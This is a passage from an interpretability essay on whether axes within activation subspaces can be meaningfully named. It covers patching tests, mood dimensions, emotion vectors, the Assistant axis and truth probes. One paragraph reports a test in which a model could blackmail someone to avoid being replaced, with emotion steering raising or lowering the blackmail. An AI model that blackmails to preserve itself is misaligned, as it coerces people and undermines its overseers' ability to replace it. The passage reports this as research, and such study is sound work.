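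Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that changing only 4% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and that Makelov and colleagues invited overfitting in another experiment by fitting a direction to a single pair of facts. The overfitting criticism is right, but the first argument is less persuasive because several parts of a model can contribute to one answer, and a part that halves the preference still matters.

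Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects the third unit in the toy network, even though that unit plainly produces the output. They remove its null-space part and calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale the remaining vector to length one, which the patching formula assumes. With the correct length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The suspicious direction also passes, because removing its null-space part leaves the same line. The test therefore can't separate the two in a network with only one output, although it is more informative in GPT-2.

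Infinitely many directions pass the original patching test in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues also note that the network's linear hidden layer can be rotated so that the suspicious direction takes over the third unit's role. In their real examples, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model, which makes the distinction less arbitrary.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

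DAS limits the search to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map from hidden states to variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that for any output, each layer has some hidden state that leads to it. A flexible enough map can then act as a lookup table that assigns to each swap a hidden state that already produces the output the algorithm predicts.

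Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the two-names task on Pythia language models. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. Similarly, researchers have obtained good descriptions for SAE latents in random transformers. The maps also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task. Rotations were a better test, because their accuracy roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's performance as it learned.

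The choice of map can also change where a variable appears to be. In the equality network, rotations worked well in the first layer and poorly in the third, but nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. Researchers who used only rotations might conclude that the third layer lacks the variable, when the layer may encode it nonlinearly.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not cover new inputs. When they fitted a map on one set of names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. Testing on new names, wordings and answer formats therefore rules out many accidental solutions, but no amount of such testing makes the preference for linear maps a finding about the model.

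### Constraints that narrow the choice

A useful constraint is that the patched activation could occur when the network runs normally. The toy network's hidden activations always have the form (x, 0, x), so this rules out the patched activation (3, 2, 1). It also rules out (1, 0, 5), which results from patching the third unit alone. Only patching along (1, 0, 1) always satisfies the constraint, and a difference of means would find the same direction.

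Another constraint is to exclude everything that has no effect on the output. This rules out (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected first unit, and leaves (0, 2, 1), the direction the output is read from. Patching along either direction, scaled to length one, changes the output from 1 to 5. However, (1, 0, 1) describes how the input changes the activation, while (0, 2, 1) describes how the activation changes the output. A researcher who says that a direction "carries" x needs to specify which they mean.

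Measuring more outputs also helps. Suppose the book review model gives a star rating that depends only on the favourable coordinate and produces a greeting that depends only on the formal one. Steering along (1, 0) changes the rating but not the greeting, while steering along (1, 1) changes both. A rule that each direction must change only one output would select "favourable" and "formal". However, the result depends partly on which outputs the researcher measures. If the researcher instead measured the sum and the difference of the two coordinates, the same rule would select "courteous praise" and the contrast between favourable and formal. The rule is most convincing when the model computes the outputs separately, as it does the inputs to different attention heads, and when nobody chose them to match the proposed names.

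## Can a subspace be real when its axes are not?

Psychologists who study mood ask people how well words such as "excited", "calm" and "sad" describe their feelings. Two dimensions account for much of the correlation between the answers. Psychologists have largely agreed on the plane these dimensions span, but they disagree about which axes to use to describe it.

### Two pairs of axes for mood

In 1980 James Russell described this plane with one axis for *valence*, how pleasant a mood is, and another for *arousal*, how activated the person feels. In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen preferred axes rotated about 45 degrees from Russell's. Their "positive affect" runs from sluggish to enthusiastic, and their "negative affect" from calm to distressed. A calm, contented person with a valence of 1 and an arousal of −1 has a positive affect of 0 and a negative affect of −1.41. The same mood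 is pleasant and inactive on Russell's axes, but only low in distress on Watson and Tellegen's.

Russell's evidence came partly from how people judge mood words. When he mapped 28 of them by similarity, they formed a rough circle with pleasant words opposite unpleasant ones. Donald Green and colleagues later found that happiness and sadness looked almost like opposites once they corrected for errors in the ratings, which supported a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant.

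Watson and Tellegen reanalysed earlier studies of self-reported mood and used Varimax rotation to find their axes, positive and negative affect. The rotation is weak evidence for these axes, because simple structure depends on which items a questionnaire includes. A questionnaire full of words like "enthusiastic" and "distressed" will favour axes that pass through them. Their better evidence was that positive affect is higher in extraverted people and accompanies social activity, while negative affect is higher in neurotic people and accompanies stress.

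By 1999 the two sides had come much closer, and neither had to give up its axes. Michelle Yik, Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett fitted both pairs of axes to the same ratings and found that each pair could explain most of the variation in the other. Watson, Tellegen and colleagues renamed their axes "positive activation" and "negative activation", which made the role of arousal explicit. The plane itself is less certain, since some psychologists argue that energy and tension are separate kinds of arousal, which would require a third dimension.

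### Valence and arousal in a language model

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar plane in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories that conveyed the emotion without naming it. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, then calculated the principal components of the resulting 171 vectors.

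The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene or reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. The researchers identified these components with valence and arousal. For the 45 words with published human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

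Positive and negative activation would have matched the human ratings equally well on average. Suppose the two components are scaled to equal variance and, across the 45 words, are uncorrelated with each other, as are the two ratings. Rotating both pairs of axes by 45 degrees then leaves the average correlation unchanged at (0.81 + 0.66)/2 ≈ 0.74. So the ratings are good evidence that the model's plane resembles the human one, but they don't favour Russell's names for the axes over Watson and Tellegen's.

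The model's own axes were not entirely stable either. In some layers, arousal lay along a mixture of the second and third components. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's, although the emotions were arranged similarly in both sets, so no single line in the model represents valence. The researchers consider the geometry a sanity check and expect a simple text-embedding model to show something similar.

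Steering showed that the emotion vectors affect behaviour, but the main experiments used vectors for single emotions, not the components. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across all 171 emotions, an emotion's valence correlated strongly with its association with the model's preferences (r = 0.76), which is a reason to use a valence axis when describing preferences.

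A different axis might better explain other behaviour. In a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, adding the "desperate" vector increased blackmail and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. That looks more like an effect of negative activation. But subtracting the vector for "nervous", another tense and unpleasant emotion, also increased blackmail. Neither pair of axes explains this easily, and the plane may leave out what matters, since 59% of the variance in the emotion vectors lies outside it.

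### What principal components depend on

Principal components depend on the sample, which in the emotion experiment was the list of words. Every word counted equally, and the list contained many more words for fear than for peacefulness. By a rough calculation, adding 46 words, half near "panicked" and half near "serene", would turn the first component by 22.5 degrees, halfway from valence to negative activation, without any change to the model. This assumes that the new words' vectors have typical lengths and the usual 41% of their squared length in the plane.

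The components also depend on the scale of the coordinates, which is another form of the dependence on the inner product. In the book review example, the first component was "courteous praise" because the favourable and formal coordinates varied equally and tended to rise together. If they correlate at 0.3 and we double every formal coordinate, the first component moves to within 11 degrees of "formal". In a residual stream, a coordinate that varies 30 times as widely as the others has as much variance as 900 of them, so a single outlier dimension could determine the first component.

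When two variances are nearly equal, even a small change in the sample can turn the axes a long way. For *n* Gaussian data points, the standard error of the first component's angle within the plane, in radians, is approximately

√(λ₁λ₂/n)/(λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two variances. With variances of 26 and 15 and 171 points, this is about 8 degrees. With variances of 1.1 and 1.0 it would be about 46 degrees, which means that the data would hardly determine the axes at all. The plane can still be well determined in that case, provided that both variances are much larger than the third.

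### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used principal components to study the characters a language model can play. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and to answer 1,200 prompts in each. After discarding roles the models didn't play convincingly, they averaged the activations over each role's answers, treating full and partial role-play separately, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. They named each component based on the roles near each end.

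| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Role-playing to Assistant-like | Role-playing to Assistant-like | Role-playing to Assistant-like |
| Second | Informal to systematic | Collective to individual | Collective to individual |
| Third | Solitary to relational? | Empathetic to blunt? | Passionate to robotic? |

The question marks are Lu and colleagues' own. The roles' positions on the first component correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the third, the correlation was only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and both correlated weakly with Gemma. Gemma's second and third components seem to span a different plane from the other models'. A rotation within the same plane is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would lower the correlations on both components equally, and Gemma's second component still correlated with the others' at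 up to about 0.6.

Evidence from outside the list of roles supports the name of the first component. When the models answered as themselves, their average activation lay almost at one end of this component but well inside the range of roles on the others. However, when the list contained 240 character traits instead of roles, the first component ran from "regulated" to "reactive" in Gemma and Qwen and from "agreeable" to "antagonistic" in Llama. These names are compatible with an Assistant-like end, but someone who had started with traits might have called the axis "self-control".

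For their main experiments, the researchers defined the Assistant axis differently, as the model's average activation when answering as itself minus its average over fully played roles. This is a single direction, so there is no rotation to choose, but it still depends on which roles are in the list. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models, so the angle between them could still be as large as the one between the two sides' axes for mood.

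Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim to be someone else, sometimes in mystical prose. Steering towards it reduced harmful answers to prompts that ask a model to adopt a dangerous persona. *Activation capping*, which keeps the projection from falling below a minimum, cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of ability.

Steering along the first component had similar effects to steering along the difference of averages, so successful steering did not identify a unique direction. But capping along the first component prevented fewer harmful answers, which is some evidence for the difference of averages. In another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest. The researchers therefore recommend the difference of averages for new models.

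### Axes of variance and axes of computation

Even a stable principal component need not correspond to a step in the model's computation. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat the layers of a transformer as successive moments in time. They describe an activation x with a list of functions Ψ(x), chosen so that one layer's effect is approximately linear:

Ψ(next x) = AΨ(x) + Bu

Here u is the input that attention brings from other text positions. The eigenvectors of A are the *modes*, the directions that A only rescales. Dhor and Chen prove that the modes and the principal components cannot coincide if A is *non-normal*, meaning it has no complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

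A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose A has rows (0.9, 0.4) and (0, 0.5). It multiplies (1, 0) by 0.9 and (1, −1) by 0.5, so these are the modes, and they are 45 degrees apart. Principal components are perpendicular whatever the data, so they can't match both modes. In the models that Dhor and Chen measured, the modes were far from perpendicular.

This doesn't make the modes better axes for interpretation. When GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, the modes predicted the effects of removing parts of the model better than random directions did, but worse than principal components did. The data uniquely determine A's eigenvalues, which are the same in every coordinate system. The eigenvalues describe how strongly the modes grow or shrink between layers, but not what any mode represents.

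### Circles and curves

Sometimes the shape of the activations in a subspace carries the meaning, and no pair of axes is worth naming. One example is the circle formed by activations for the seven days of the week. In their original data, Engels and colleagues found the days at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To test whether the gaps had meaning, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday" and found that the activations moved towards the next day, while "very early" moved them towards the previous one.

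*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined whether ordinary text uses these gaps. It took web excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six, giving seven versions with the same preceding text. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations together. Subtracting each excerpt's average activation left seven clusters, each with a scatter of 0.23 times the circle's radius. Neighbouring days on a regular heptagon are about 0.87 radii apart, so the clusters were fairly distinct.

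The two results are compatible, because an unusual phrase can reach a region that ordinary text seldom does. What we should name depends on whether the positions between the days carry meaning. If the model uses only the seven clusters, each day has its own ray, and those seven directions are special even though no pair of perpendicular axes is. If the positions in between carry meaning, the rays just mark seven points on a continuous scale.

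*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) shows that both descriptions can be useful. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines of text, a task in which the model has to track how many characters are already on the line to decide whether another word fits. The researchers found ten sparse dictionary features that respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve in the six-dimensional subspace.

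The ten features lie at intervals along this curve, and the two or three that are active at a time approximate the positions in between. Gurnee and colleagues therefore interpret the structure either as a set of discrete features or as a curve on which position represents the count. When they replaced only the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place. As with a DAS swap, this is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but not evidence for any particular axes within it.

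The model uses more than one of the curve's dimensions. A researcher who relied on a linear probe might have missed this, because the probe predicted the count very accurately (R² = 0.985) from a single direction. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to align with the curve for the line width at a particular offset, so that the inner product is large when the line is nearly full. This comparison depends on how the points are arranged relative to each other, so it would work equally well if we described the subspace with different axes.

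### Turning the axes of truth

In other cases, choosing better axes solves a practical problem. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained why probes for truth can fail on negated statements, using a two-dimensional subspace that they found in models from several families. One direction in this subspace separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but with the opposite sign for negated statements.

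Suppose each direction contributes equally. The four kinds of statement then have these coordinates:

| Statement | General truth | Direction that flips |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris is in Spain" (false) | −1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Spain" (true) | 1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can use either coordinate, and a typical fitting method will use both equally, along (0.71, 0.71). The two affirmative statements project to 1.41 and −1.41, but both negated statements project to zero, so the probe can't distinguish the true one from the false one. If the probe weighted the second direction more than the first, it would label the true negated statement false and the false one true. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets researchers separate the two directions and use only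 the general one.

The second direction also has a plausible meaning. Its coordinate is positive whenever the claim without the "not" is true, so it is positive for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A model could use this coordinate and whether the sentence is negated to compute whether the whole sentence is true.

An automatic method that selects sparse or heavy-tailed coordinates would have chosen the wrong axes for lie detection. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, every statement in the table has only one nonzero coordinate. One axis then gives the truth of affirmative statements and the other gives the truth of negated ones. The kurtosis along each axis rises from 1 to 2, so Varimax would choose this pair. These descriptions of the axes would also be accurate, but neither axis alone would make a reliable lie detector, because a detector has to work on both kinds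 of statement.
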